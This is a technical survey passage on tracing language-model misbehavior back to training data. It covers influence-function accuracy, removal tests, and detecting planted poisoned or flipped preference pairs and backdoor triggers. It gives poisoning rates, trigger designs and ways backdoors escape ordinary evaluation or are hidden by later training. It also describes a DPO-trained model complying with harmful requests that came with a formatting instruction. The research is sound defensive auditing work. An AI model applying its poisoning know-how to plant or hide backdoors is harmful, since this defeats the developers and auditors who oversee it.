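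For a removal test, the number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the change an investigator hopes to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per condition. If the misbehavior rate varies by 5 percentage points from run to run, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 16 runs with the flagged examples and 16 without them. Detecting a 1-point drop takes about 400 of each. Generating more answers from a single retrained model makes the measurement of that model more precise, but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

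### The dispute over accuracy

Influence functions did poorly in early tests on deep networks, as Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in their 2021 paper, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. In 2022, Bae and colleagues replied with the argument described earlier, that influence functions estimate a different quantity from the one leave-one-out retraining measures.

The reply explains why the scores failed the test, but an auditor still wants to know what removing the examples would do. Matlin and colleagues distinguish the counterfactuals of removing an example, reweighting it, and changing the data mixture, and warn that an estimate for one does not justify an estimate for another. In 2024, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* reported that influence functions failed on language models too.

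These results are partly out of date because they concern approximations. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested the exact calculation described earlier. It fixes the sources of randomness in training, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how models trained this way turn out on average.

They removed random sets of 1 percent of the training examples and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they instruction-tuned with an adapter. The best existing method scored about 0.25 on the images, and on Gemma-2B existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the sizes of the effects nearly right, while the predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK were off by orders of magnitude. The comparison puts those two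 methods at a disadvantage because they predict the average over many runs. But it shows that extrapolating from a small change in the examples' weights can work on a language model if the calculation is exact.

The extrapolation gets worse as a larger share of the examples is removed, and MAGIC's accuracy had declined by the time Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20 percent. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one calculation covers every possible subset, but each query needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which slightly changing one example's weight only slightly changes the model, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were enough to make the training that follows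 smooth. This is encouraging for preference training, which starts from a model that has already been trained.

MAGIC's scores were less reliable over a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* applied MAGIC to GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over the full 30,518 steps of an 86-million-parameter model, 45 percent of the scores overflowed to unusable values. Clipping the calculation kept the numbers finite, but the LDS was then only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, and with 12 retrained subsets each, neither result was distinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps, MAGIC's median LDS was at least 0.86 on a 152-million-parameter model, while a simple gradient comparison scored close to zero on the same retrained models.

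Even accurate scores may apply to only one run. When the researchers scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlation between the scores was never above 0.09. A list of the hundred worst examples from one such run would therefore be nearly random for another.

Results for whole types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among the most helpful and most harmful blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. With all the worked examples removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so this result is partly about format. It is still a reason to group similar pairs in an audit and test them together.

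Fine-tuning seems less sensitive to the seed. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from different seeds of the same model agreed fairly well, though they used approximate methods at the final checkpoint. Preference training is closer to their setting than to training from scratch.

### Detection and removal in DATE-LM

DATE-LM's toxicity test is closer to an auditor's problem. Jiao and colleagues mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned two models of about 1 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. They tested unsafe examples from three sources separately. The safety classifier WildGuard found the unsafe examples with an average precision of 0.83, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LESS. When the data also contained refusals of harmful requests, WildGuard stayed at 0.82, but LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52 because it mistook many refusals for unsafe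 examples.

The researchers then removed each method's top 30 examples from the version without added refusals and retrained. The table shows the percentage of the 8B model's responses that a judge model gave the worst safety rating.

| Source of unsafe examples | Nothing removed | WildGuard's top 30 removed | LESS's top 30 removed | No unsafe examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
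| XSTest-response | 86.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

LESS led to a lower unsafe rate than WildGuard in all nine comparisons, here and on both smaller models, so its advantage is probably real. The individual numbers are much less reliable. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples appears to have made the model safer than removing all 97 unsafe ones, which is hard to explain except as noise. With the smaller Pythia model, LESS ranked the JailbreakBench examples perfectly, yet the unsafe rate rose from 38.7 to 42.0 percent after they were removed. Each figure is an average over five rounds of generating answers, which doesn't capture variation between training runs.

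The results also depended heavily on the choice of query. The detection results above used responses from the held-out part of each unsafe dataset as the query. With Pythia's own unsafe responses instead, LESS's average precision on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002. This is a serious problem because an auditor would normally start from what the model wrote, unless the query isolates the bad behavior from everything else in the response.

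### Filtering bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo and colleagues addressed both weaknesses by using a more careful query and many more training runs. In the career-advice experiment described earlier, they tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, then asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, ten times each. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and they counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

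The query weights each answer's gradient by how far the answer's rating is above or below the average for the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore have weights with opposite signs, and whatever their gradients have in common tends to cancel. Using only half the questions for the query made little difference to the results.

For each filtering condition, 12 models were trained, one for each combination of four random initializations and three data orders. The table shows the average misalignment rates after removing 20 percent of the examples.

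| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

With 440 answers per model, a rate near 45 percent has a sampling error of about 2.4 points if the answers are independent, so a 5-point difference between two single models could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 12 models reduces the sampling error to 0.7 points and also removes much of the variation between training runs.

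The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant barely changed the results, and ranking examples by length or training loss predicted little. Similar gaps appeared for bad advice about cars and education. Gradient similarity is faster than EK-FAC and did almost as well, which supports using it, at least for this kind of fine-tuning.

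The scores predicted the effect of retraining across the whole ranking. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 points compared with a random tenth, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. But when they removed the top fifth of the full dataset, the model still gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. The remaining examples trained the model toward much the same behavior, and as little as a random 5 percent of the data was enough to produce the usual rate of misalignment. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that redundancy lowers attribution performance.

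The result is good evidence that the scores find examples with larger effects, but much weaker evidence that removing those examples would repair a model. An auditor who looked only at the 5-point drop might conclude that the scores were poor, when the larger problem was the amount of redundant bad advice in the dataset.

### Why the better classifier did not filter better

WildGuard was better than EK-FAC at separating good advice from bad in an equal mix (AUC 0.9998 versus 0.917), but no better at choosing which 20 percent of the examples to remove.

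Part of the explanation is that AUC covers the whole ranking, while the filter uses only one end of it. All the examples WildGuard removed were bad advice, as were 96 percent of those EK-FAC removed. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, that would be 2,000 bad examples for WildGuard and 1,920 for EK-FAC. If the examples' effects add up and losing the 80 good ones does no harm, the bad examples EK-FAC removed need to be only about 4 percent more influential on average to match WildGuard's. The earlier experiment, in which every example was bad, shows that bad examples differ in influence by far more than that.

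A perfect AUC for separating good examples from bad ones therefore doesn't show which bad examples matter most. It also doesn't show whether a method can find labels that are correct but have side effects, since a harm classifier isn't designed to flag them. WildGuard is still the more sensible choice for removing everything harmful. In this experiment, both methods could find a fifth of the data that produced no misalignment when the researchers trained on it alone.

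### Scores from other models and other methods

An outside auditor may not have access to the model in question and have to use another. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned. For each, removing the most influential fifth of the data left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. Scores from one model also helped filter the data for another, even across families, but usually less than the target model's own scores did.

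A substitute model from the same family did not reliably give better scores, and the best scores sometimes came from a different family. Scores could transfer well from one model size to another but less well in the opposite direction. If the auditor must use a substitute, they should retrain it to check its scores, then treat the flagged examples as leads for the original model.

Changing the method can alter a ranking even more than changing the model. For the comparison described earlier, Schoenegger and Roth tuned each of seven base models on five datasets. They grouped the methods into four families, according to whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Agreement between families was low across models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

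Methods within a family agreed only moderately when the researchers compared complete rankings. They agreed more when the test was which of two examples ranks higher. But on a general instruction-tuning dataset, even two gradient methods, one with Adam's scaling and one with the Hessian, agreed on only 56 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For that dataset, an auditor could not substitute the method that needs less compute for the other.

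The pairwise test is also easier to pass than it sounds. It fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a method that ranks examples in exactly the reverse order would count as a good predictor. This could be one reason Schoenegger and Roth found strong pairwise agreement but almost no rank correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions.

### Which model sizes researchers have tested

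| Study | Largest language model | What the researchers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Vary and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 400 random subsets, 20 seeds each |
| *MathaMAGICal* | 152 million | 48 subsets for each 100-step stretch |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, 2 billion | random subsets, with the seed fixed |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | data without the top-ranked examples |
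| Paulo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 14 billion | filtered data, 12 runs per condition |

The strongest evidence that scores can predict what retraining shows comes from models of at most 2 billion parameters. For models of 7 to 14 billion, removal tests on fine-tuned models show that removing the top-ranked examples has a larger effect than removing the bottom-ranked ones, but they don't show that the scores predict the size of the effect correctly. The five studies report no retraining results for models above 14 billion parameters.

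The checks on larger models have been weaker. For Apertus-70B, Li and colleagues used a judge model to rate the relevance of the top training example that their method, LoRIF, retrieved for each of 1,000 random queries. The average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.2 for LoGra. This suggests that LoRIF's results are more useful to read, but relevance is a kind of resemblance, and the DATE-LM results show that resemblance can be a poor measure of contribution.

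None of the five studies retrained on preference pairs. They fine-tuned on responses to imitate, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well the scores work when training compares a chosen response with a rejected one. Online reinforcement learning would be even harder to test, because changing the preference data also changes the policy's rollouts.

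## Finding poisoned and mislabeled pairs that were planted

Nobody knows which pairs in an ordinary preference dataset caused a misbehavior, so researchers can't check an attribution method's results against a known answer. Instead, they plant poisoned or mislabeled pairs in the dataset and check how highly the method ranks them. They need only one trained model to test many methods this way.

A planted pair may not have changed the model, so researchers also need to confirm that the misbehavior appears. To test RepT, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The poisoned models showed the behavior on more than 99 percent of new prompts containing the trigger, while models trained on clean data never did.

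### How small a corrupted share is enough

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) poisoned preference data by adding pairs that favored answers mentioning a particular company or group in a positive or negative light. When the added pairs amounted to 4.6 percent of Anthropic's helpfulness data, the reward model preferred the planted kind of answer to the original chosen one in 88 percent of test comparisons, up from 22 percent without the poison. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8 percent. On a larger dataset from Reddit, adding 1 percent poisoned pairs raised the preference for planted answers from 65 to 90 percent.

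Training a policy with these reward models strengthened the effect. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. For 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, subject and sentiment, the share of responses expressing the planted opinion rose to at least 10 percent. The SFT data also contained planted answers, so the reward model was not the only cause.

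Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped existing labels without adding any text. In their safety test on a 7-billion-parameter model, flipping 0.3 percent of the labels made the attack succeed nearly every time, even after they applied defenses developed for other kinds of poisoning. They argue that manual screening cannot reliably catch such flips, because a strange label may be someone's honest opinion.

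*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) used a trigger to poison DPO training on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. GPT-4 rated the resulting Llama 2 7B model about as harmful when 0.5 percent of the pairs (about 212), chosen for their effect on the model, were corrupted as when 4 percent were corrupted at random. The ratings were 3.42 and 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. A clean reward model showed a somewhat weaker effect for the smaller attack, at 2.46 compared with 3.02. The most effective pairs differed from one model to another.

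The same poison can also affect models very differently. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 22 models with 3 percent of the pairs corrupted to promote a company or a political subject. With the trigger present, mentions increased by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen 1.5 14B and by less than 1 point in Yi 1.5 9B. The corrupted pairs had almost no effect on the Yi model, but a test that only counts planted pairs would still reward a method for finding them.

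In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the number of preference samples an attacker would need to force RLHF or DPO to produce a chosen policy.

### Triggered behavior and general damage

Making a model worse in general takes far more poison than creating a triggered behavior. In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, random corruption with a trigger had a stronger effect than carefully chosen corruption without one. Without a trigger, corrupting a chosen 25 percent of the pairs, more than 10,000 in their dataset, had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50 percent. Untriggered poison probably takes more pairs because it contradicts the clean ones, while a trigger lets the model fit both.

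Ordinary evaluations reveal general damage, though an investigator may have to trace it to thousands of pairs. They miss a backdoor, which may come from a few hundred pairs. Most of the poisoned models that Fu and colleagues tested differed from clean ones by less than 2 percent when the trigger was absent.

Corruption limited to one topic can also be hard to notice. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) flipped the labels of pairs related to hate speech. Flipping all of them lowered the overall accuracy of two small reward models, from 65.7 to 59.1 percent in one and from 66.7 to 63.4 percent in the other. Flipping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the first and 1 point in the second. A developer with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect corruption.

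A model can also learn poisoned preferences without acting on them reliably. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned. After training, one model preferred the poisoned response in 98.7 percent of those pairs, up from 6.5 percent, and another in 99.6 percent, up from 1.3 percent. These preferences carried over only partly to the models' responses to new prompts. The paper suggests that the carryover was partial because DPO raises one response relative to another and does not directly maximize the poisoned response's probability. If the margins on the poisoned pairs are large, ranking them by the predicted effect of relabeling should work better than ranking by the predicted effect of removal.

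Later training can hide the evidence too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the SFT data created a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time with the trigger and almost never without it. DPO on clean pairs then deactivated the backdoor. The poisoned records were still in the SFT data, but the final model no longer showed a behavior to trace back to them.

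### Detecting flipped labels in Anthropic's data

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find labels flipped to imitate a biased labeler. They used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data for each of two biases. They flipped 984 labels (6.56 percent) to favor the longer response in one set, and about 626 (4.17 percent) to favor the more sycophantic response in the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how sycophantic the responses were. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56, close to the 0.62 between two human raters.

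The researchers then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and scored every pair with the compressed version of DataInf described earlier. Compression changed the AUC by less than 0.01. For the length test, they used the loss on 2,629 validation pairs in which the chosen response was shorter as the query. For the sycophancy test, they used the loss on 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic.

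| Method | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Reward model's confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of its prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
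| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

Nearest neighbors and Mahalanobis distance detect outliers by measuring how far a pair's activations lie from those of the validation pairs. They did poorly even though the researchers used their knowledge of which pairs were planted to pick the best layer for them. This makes sense, because a flipped pair contains ordinary text with the wrong label.

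Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o the two responses in each pair, along with three worked examples, and asked which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence function found 5.3 percent more of the planted length flips than GPT-4o and 14.8 percent more of the sycophancy flips. The influence function's query contained many more examples of the suspected bias than GPT-4o's prompt did, but giving Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 50 examples did not improve its results. Both language models date from 2024, so current models might well do better.

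Even with an AUC of 0.8, an investigator would have to read many pairs. To catch 80 percent of the planted length flips, they would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and 787 of the flagged pairs would be planted. For sycophancy, they would have to flag more than half the dataset, and only 6 percent of the flagged pairs would be planted, compared with 4 percent of pairs picked at random. An investigator with limited time would do better to look only at the top of the ranking.

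In every planted length flip, the chosen response is the longer one, so a simple rule that flags every pair with a longer chosen response would find them all. The rule would also flag roughly 70 percent of the other pairs, about twice the influence function's false alarm rate at the 80 percent setting.

The method doesn't need many validation pairs, since its AUC stopped improving after about 50 for length and 100 for sycophancy. But the results depend on which pairs are used. When Min and colleagues used validation pairs in which the longer response was better, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, which almost exactly reverses the original ranking. This suggests that the scores mostly reflected length, not whether a label was correct. A mixed validation set worked, but less well than the original set.

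The validation pairs also have to resemble the training data. Using 145 pairs with short preferred answers from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.620, about the same as the AUC from using the reward model's confidence. HelpSteer2's prompts are more varied, and its answers come from a newer model. An auditor who writes a few test prompts from scratch could easily create a mismatch this large.

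### What happened after relabeling

Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. The table shows the percentage of validation pairs that each model ranked correctly. The combined columns are averages weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

| Training labels | Shorter response better | Longer response better | Combined, length | Less sycophantic better | More sycophantic better | Combined, sycophancy |
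|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted flips | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 55.6 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Relabeled: half the number planted | 54.5 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 62.0 | 73.3 | 67.3 |
| Relabeled: the number planted | 59.4 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Relabeled: 1.5 times the number planted | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 74.0 | 67.9 |

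Relabeling clearly moved both reward models in the intended direction. With the most relabeling, accuracy on the targeted pairs was higher than that of a model trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the method also corrected biased labels already in Anthropic's data.

The improvement looks more modest in the combined columns. Most of the gain on short answers was offset by losses on long ones, as would happen if relabeling simply taught the model to prefer shorter text. In the length test, even the model trained on the original labels got only 49 percent of all validation pairs right, no better than guessing, so it is a poor model for testing a repair. The sycophancy results are more encouraging, but the final gain over the original labels is 7 pairs out of 321, and the researchers measured it on the same validation pairs they had used to choose which labels to reverse.

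Influence scores can also help correct a labeler's overall approach rather than individual labels. Min and colleagues simulated a labeler who gave the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity when comparing answers. They scored this labeler's 8,218 pairs against 432 pairs labeled by a simulated expert, then used the scores to estimate better weights. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 percent, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 percent. Real labelers would be harder to correct, because they may also disagree about how correct or coherent an answer is.

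### Errors that nobody planted

The 47 mislabeled pairs mentioned earlier come from Min and colleagues' test on Anthropic's unaltered data. For each bias, four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, reviewed the 100 highest-scoring pairs, shuffled and with their labels hidden. They also reviewed 100 random pairs from each sample.

| Pairs reviewed | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
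| Length: top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method found mislabeled pairs 3.6 times as often as random selection did for length, and 1.7 times as often for sycophancy. This is better evidence of practical value than the test with planted errors, because nobody planted these. But more than a third of the labels in each top 100 were correct, and reversing them would have introduced new errors.

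The random samples also suggest that some of the apparent false alarms in the planted test were probably real mistakes. The answer key treats every unaltered label as correct. If 13 percent of those labels in the length dataset were wrong, it contained about 1,800 natural errors in addition to the 984 planted ones. If 33 percent were wrong in the sycophancy dataset, it contained about 4,700 natural errors, more than seven times the number planted.

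Fein and Aranguiz-Dias planted no errors in their preference-pruning study. The 1.5 percent gain in accuracy mentioned earlier, which was not statistically significant, came from removing the 10 percent of pairs with the most harmful scores. With 1,000 test pairs, the sampling error of each accuracy figure is about 1.5 points, as large as the gain. They also cite an estimate that 20 to 40 percent of preference data is noisy. If that holds here, removing 10 percent of the pairs would have left at least half of the noise even with a perfect ranking.

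Two other details make the result hard to interpret. To save computation, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained on the summaries without the posts they summarized. The reward model therefore could not score summaries for accuracy, so a label that correctly favored the more accurate summary could look like a mistake. Influence functions and direct gradient comparison also ranked mostly the same pairs as the worst, so the difference between their retraining results may be partly noise.

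### When nobody knows the trigger

The planted biases in Min and colleagues' tests affected the reward model's scores on ordinary prompts. A backdoor is harder to trace because the query has to set it off. In the RepT tests, the query was a bad response to a prompt that already contained the trigger, and most gradient methods still did poorly. Li and colleagues attributed this to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. They used SFT data, so their results don't show how well any of these methods would find a backdoor in preference pairs.

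If the query prompts don't contain the trigger, the model shows almost no misbehavior for the method to trace, so the top-ranked pairs may be unrelated to the backdoor.

Scoring each pair by its effect on its own loss can be done without knowing the trigger, but it can make consistent poison look less suspicious than a single labeling mistake. When poisoned pairs share a trigger, each has less effect on its own loss because the model can learn the same behavior from the others. In the linear case described earlier, each of $c$ identical copies has a leverage of at most $1/c$, so each of 200 copies would have a leverage of at most 0.005.

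Another option is to find the trigger first. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests ways to do this when the auditor has the model but not its training data. Three gradient-based methods for constructing prompts never recovered the trigger. Instead, they produced strings that acted like general-purpose jailbreaks. An attribution query containing such a string would probably point to the causes of a general weakness in the model's safety training.

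In a much simpler approach, *ToxScreen* tested a list of candidate strings and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. An investigator who has the preference dataset can take candidates from its prompts, starting with phrases that appear unusually often. But the investigator needs some idea of what the bad behavior is to measure how often each string produces it.

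Some backdoors are triggered by a topic or tone rather than a fixed phrase. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* makes a model write negatively about a person or organization whenever they come up. *GREAT* (2025) studies triggers based on the emotional content of a prompt. For these backdoors, comparing the model's behavior across topics and tones is likely to be more useful than searching for strings.

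A model can also respond to triggers that never appear in its training data. Fu and colleagues marked clean pairs with the years 2022 and 2023 and poisoned pairs with 2024 and 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although no training pair mentioned those years. A search for "2027" in the dataset would find nothing, but an attribution query with that year might still lead to the poisoned pairs, since the model responds similarly to 2027 and the poisoned years.

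The best starting point is a recorded incident. If a user reports a bad response, the full prompt contains the trigger, even if nobody knows which part matters. The investigator can use the whole exchange as the query, then look for something the prompts of the top-ranked pairs have in common. RepT can also score individual response tokens, but this would not directly identify a trigger in the prompt.

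### Why planted culprits are easier to find

Researchers usually plant one cause of misbehavior at a time. Min and colleagues, for example, planted length bias and sycophancy in separate datasets. In a real dataset, the same labelers may prefer answers that are long, agreeable and confident, and these qualities often occur together. Relabeling the pairs that favor length and retraining the model would then also change how it treats agreement, so it would be hard to tell which bias had caused the original behavior.

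The researchers also know which property to test, because they planted a preference for long answers themselves and then built a validation set of short ones. This choice matters a lot, since the result drops from 0.800 to 0.202 with the opposite validation set. An auditor who knows only that users find the model annoying would have to guess which property to test.

Planted examples often differ from the data around them. Harmful requests mixed into ordinary instructions are easy to separate by subject, regardless of their effect on the model. But Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their planted answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning, and considered them hard to detect for that reason. Flipped labels are even harder to detect this way because the text does not change.

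The share of planted pairs also matters. Min and colleagues corrupted 4 to 7 percent of the labels, and Li and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the examples in their backdoor test, but poisoning 0.5 percent was enough for Pathmanathan and colleagues. If a detector had the same error rates on their 42,537 pairs as the influence function had on the length flips, it would have to flag about 14,400 pairs to catch 170 of the 212 poisoned ones, and only about 1 percent of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

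Researchers could make planted tests more realistic while still knowing which pairs were planted. They could plant several related biases in one dataset, poison well under 1 percent of the pairs, and let someone who has seen only the model's behavior choose the query. They could also include a dataset with nothing planted in it, to see whether the investigator still blames particular pairs.

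## Tracing side effects of published preference datasets

DPO taught the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, although nobody had planted anything in the preference data. In a 2026 study for Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced the change to particular preference pairs, altered the data and retrained the policy. Their results therefore show how the policy's answers changed, whereas Min and colleagues had retrained only reward models after relabeling pairs.

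### A length limit that undid refusals

The behavior appears when a harmful request comes with an instruction about form, such as a length limit or a required tone. In one example, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after DPO. When the prompt included a 50-word limit, the model still refused every time before DPO, but after DPO it complied in 95 of 100 sampled answers.

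Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. To measure it, they took 120 such prompts from the collection, sampled 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers rose sharply during DPO, but only when the prompt included the formatting instruction. The increase was even larger in OLMo 2 32B. Ai2 had published versions of the model from before and after DPO, so the researchers knew which training stage to investigate.

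Such a side effect could arise from the way Ai2 labeled the pairs. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Ai2 used the highest-graded answer as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the others. When GPT-4o gave a higher grade to an answer that complied with a harmful request than to a refusal, the resulting pair could teach the policy to comply.

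### Comparing the change in behavior with each pair

The method compares two differences in activations. For a prompt that the SFT and DPO models answer differently, the behavior vector $b$ is the activation for the new answer minus the activation for the old one. For a preference pair, the datapoint vector $d$ is the activation for the chosen response minus the activation for the rejected one:

$$b(x) = a(x,y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(x,y_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad d(z) = a(x,y_c) - a(x,y_r)$$

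Here $a(x,y)$ is the activation at layer 20, averaged over tokens. The SFT model processes all the texts, including the DPO model's answers. Xiao and Aranguri averaged $b(x)$ over 150 prompts to get a single direction, the probe $v$. They then ranked every pair by its cosine similarity to the probe:

$$s(z) = \frac{v^\top d(z)}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d(z)\rVert}$$

To find the 150 prompts, they had Grok 4, a model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests, and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept a request only if the SFT model never gave a harmful answer, with or without the instructions, and the DPO model sometimes gave one with the instructions but never without them.

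To check the probe direction, the researchers added it to the SFT model's activations while the model was answering. The model began to comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its answers to the same requests without one hardly changed. The direction therefore controls the behavior being traced. But this check doesn't involve the training data, so it can't show which pairs caused the behavior.

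The score is close to the approximation derived earlier from *Concept Influence* for preference pairs. It leaves out the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for every pair at the start of DPO. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of $d(z)$, which can change the ranking. If $v$ points along the first of two axes, a pair with the difference (0.1, 0) scores 1, while a pair with the difference (3, 4) scores only 0.6, even though its component along $v$ is 30 times as large.

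### The pairs at both ends of the ranking

In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude, sexual or insulting request and the rejected response refused. Most of the prompts asked for crude comedy about real people or fictional characters, and one asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Many of the top-ranked prompts also gave detailed instructions about tone and format, as the prompts that triggered the behavior did.

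The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, with a refusal as the chosen response. One refused request was for a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. The dataset therefore taught the model both to comply with questionable requests and to refuse some fairly innocent ones.

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of the top pairs are mislabeled, but whether they are depends on what the developer wants. A developer could reasonably allow a rude poem about a public figure but not want the model to spread false information about a competitor. The label on the poem would then be right, and the problem would be that the model generalizes from rude comedy to requests that could do real harm.

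### Removing and relabeling the flagged pairs

The researchers removed up to 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT model. For comparison, they also removed pairs at random and pairs ranked by two other methods. The first method used GPT-5-mini to rate each response's toxicity and ranked pairs by the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. The second was LESS, adapted to DPO. Its query used the same 150 prompts as the probe, with a harmful answer as the chosen response and a harmless one as the rejected response, so neither LESS nor the probe had better information about the behavior.

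| Change to the data | Share of pairs affected | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 8% | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the same pairs | 8% | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four models | probably over a third | 84% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced the behavior more than removing the top 30,000 ranked by GPT-5-mini or LESS. At the smallest removal size, however, both of the other methods outperformed the probe. The probe may therefore not give the best shortlist for an auditor who plans to read a few hundred pairs.

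The 30,000 pairs are a large group to blame, and more than a third of the behavior remained without them. The behavior seems to have been learned from pairs spread across much of the dataset, unlike a backdoor, which a few hundred pairs can create. Refusal may also be unusually easy to change by filtering. It was the only behavior that clearly changed when Rosser and Lee filtered OLMo 3's SFT data.

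Swapping a pair's labels should have a larger effect than removing the pair, even if the original labels are defensible. At the start of DPO, swapping reverses the pair's push on the model, which is twice the change from removing it. Each swapped pair then teaches the model to refuse, whatever the right answer was. Xiao and Aranguri see the larger effect as a sign that the pairs were mislabeled, but reading the pairs gives better evidence about the labels than the retraining result does.

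Removing pairs had no noticeable effect on math and instruction-following benchmarks. Swapping labels slightly lowered math scores, and swapping more pairs lowered them further. The main text reports that removal did no harm on XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, but an appendix reports slightly more such refusals after both removal and swapping. The reduction in harmful answers persisted with more varied formatting instructions, though the researchers tested this on only ten prompts.

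### What the ranking cost

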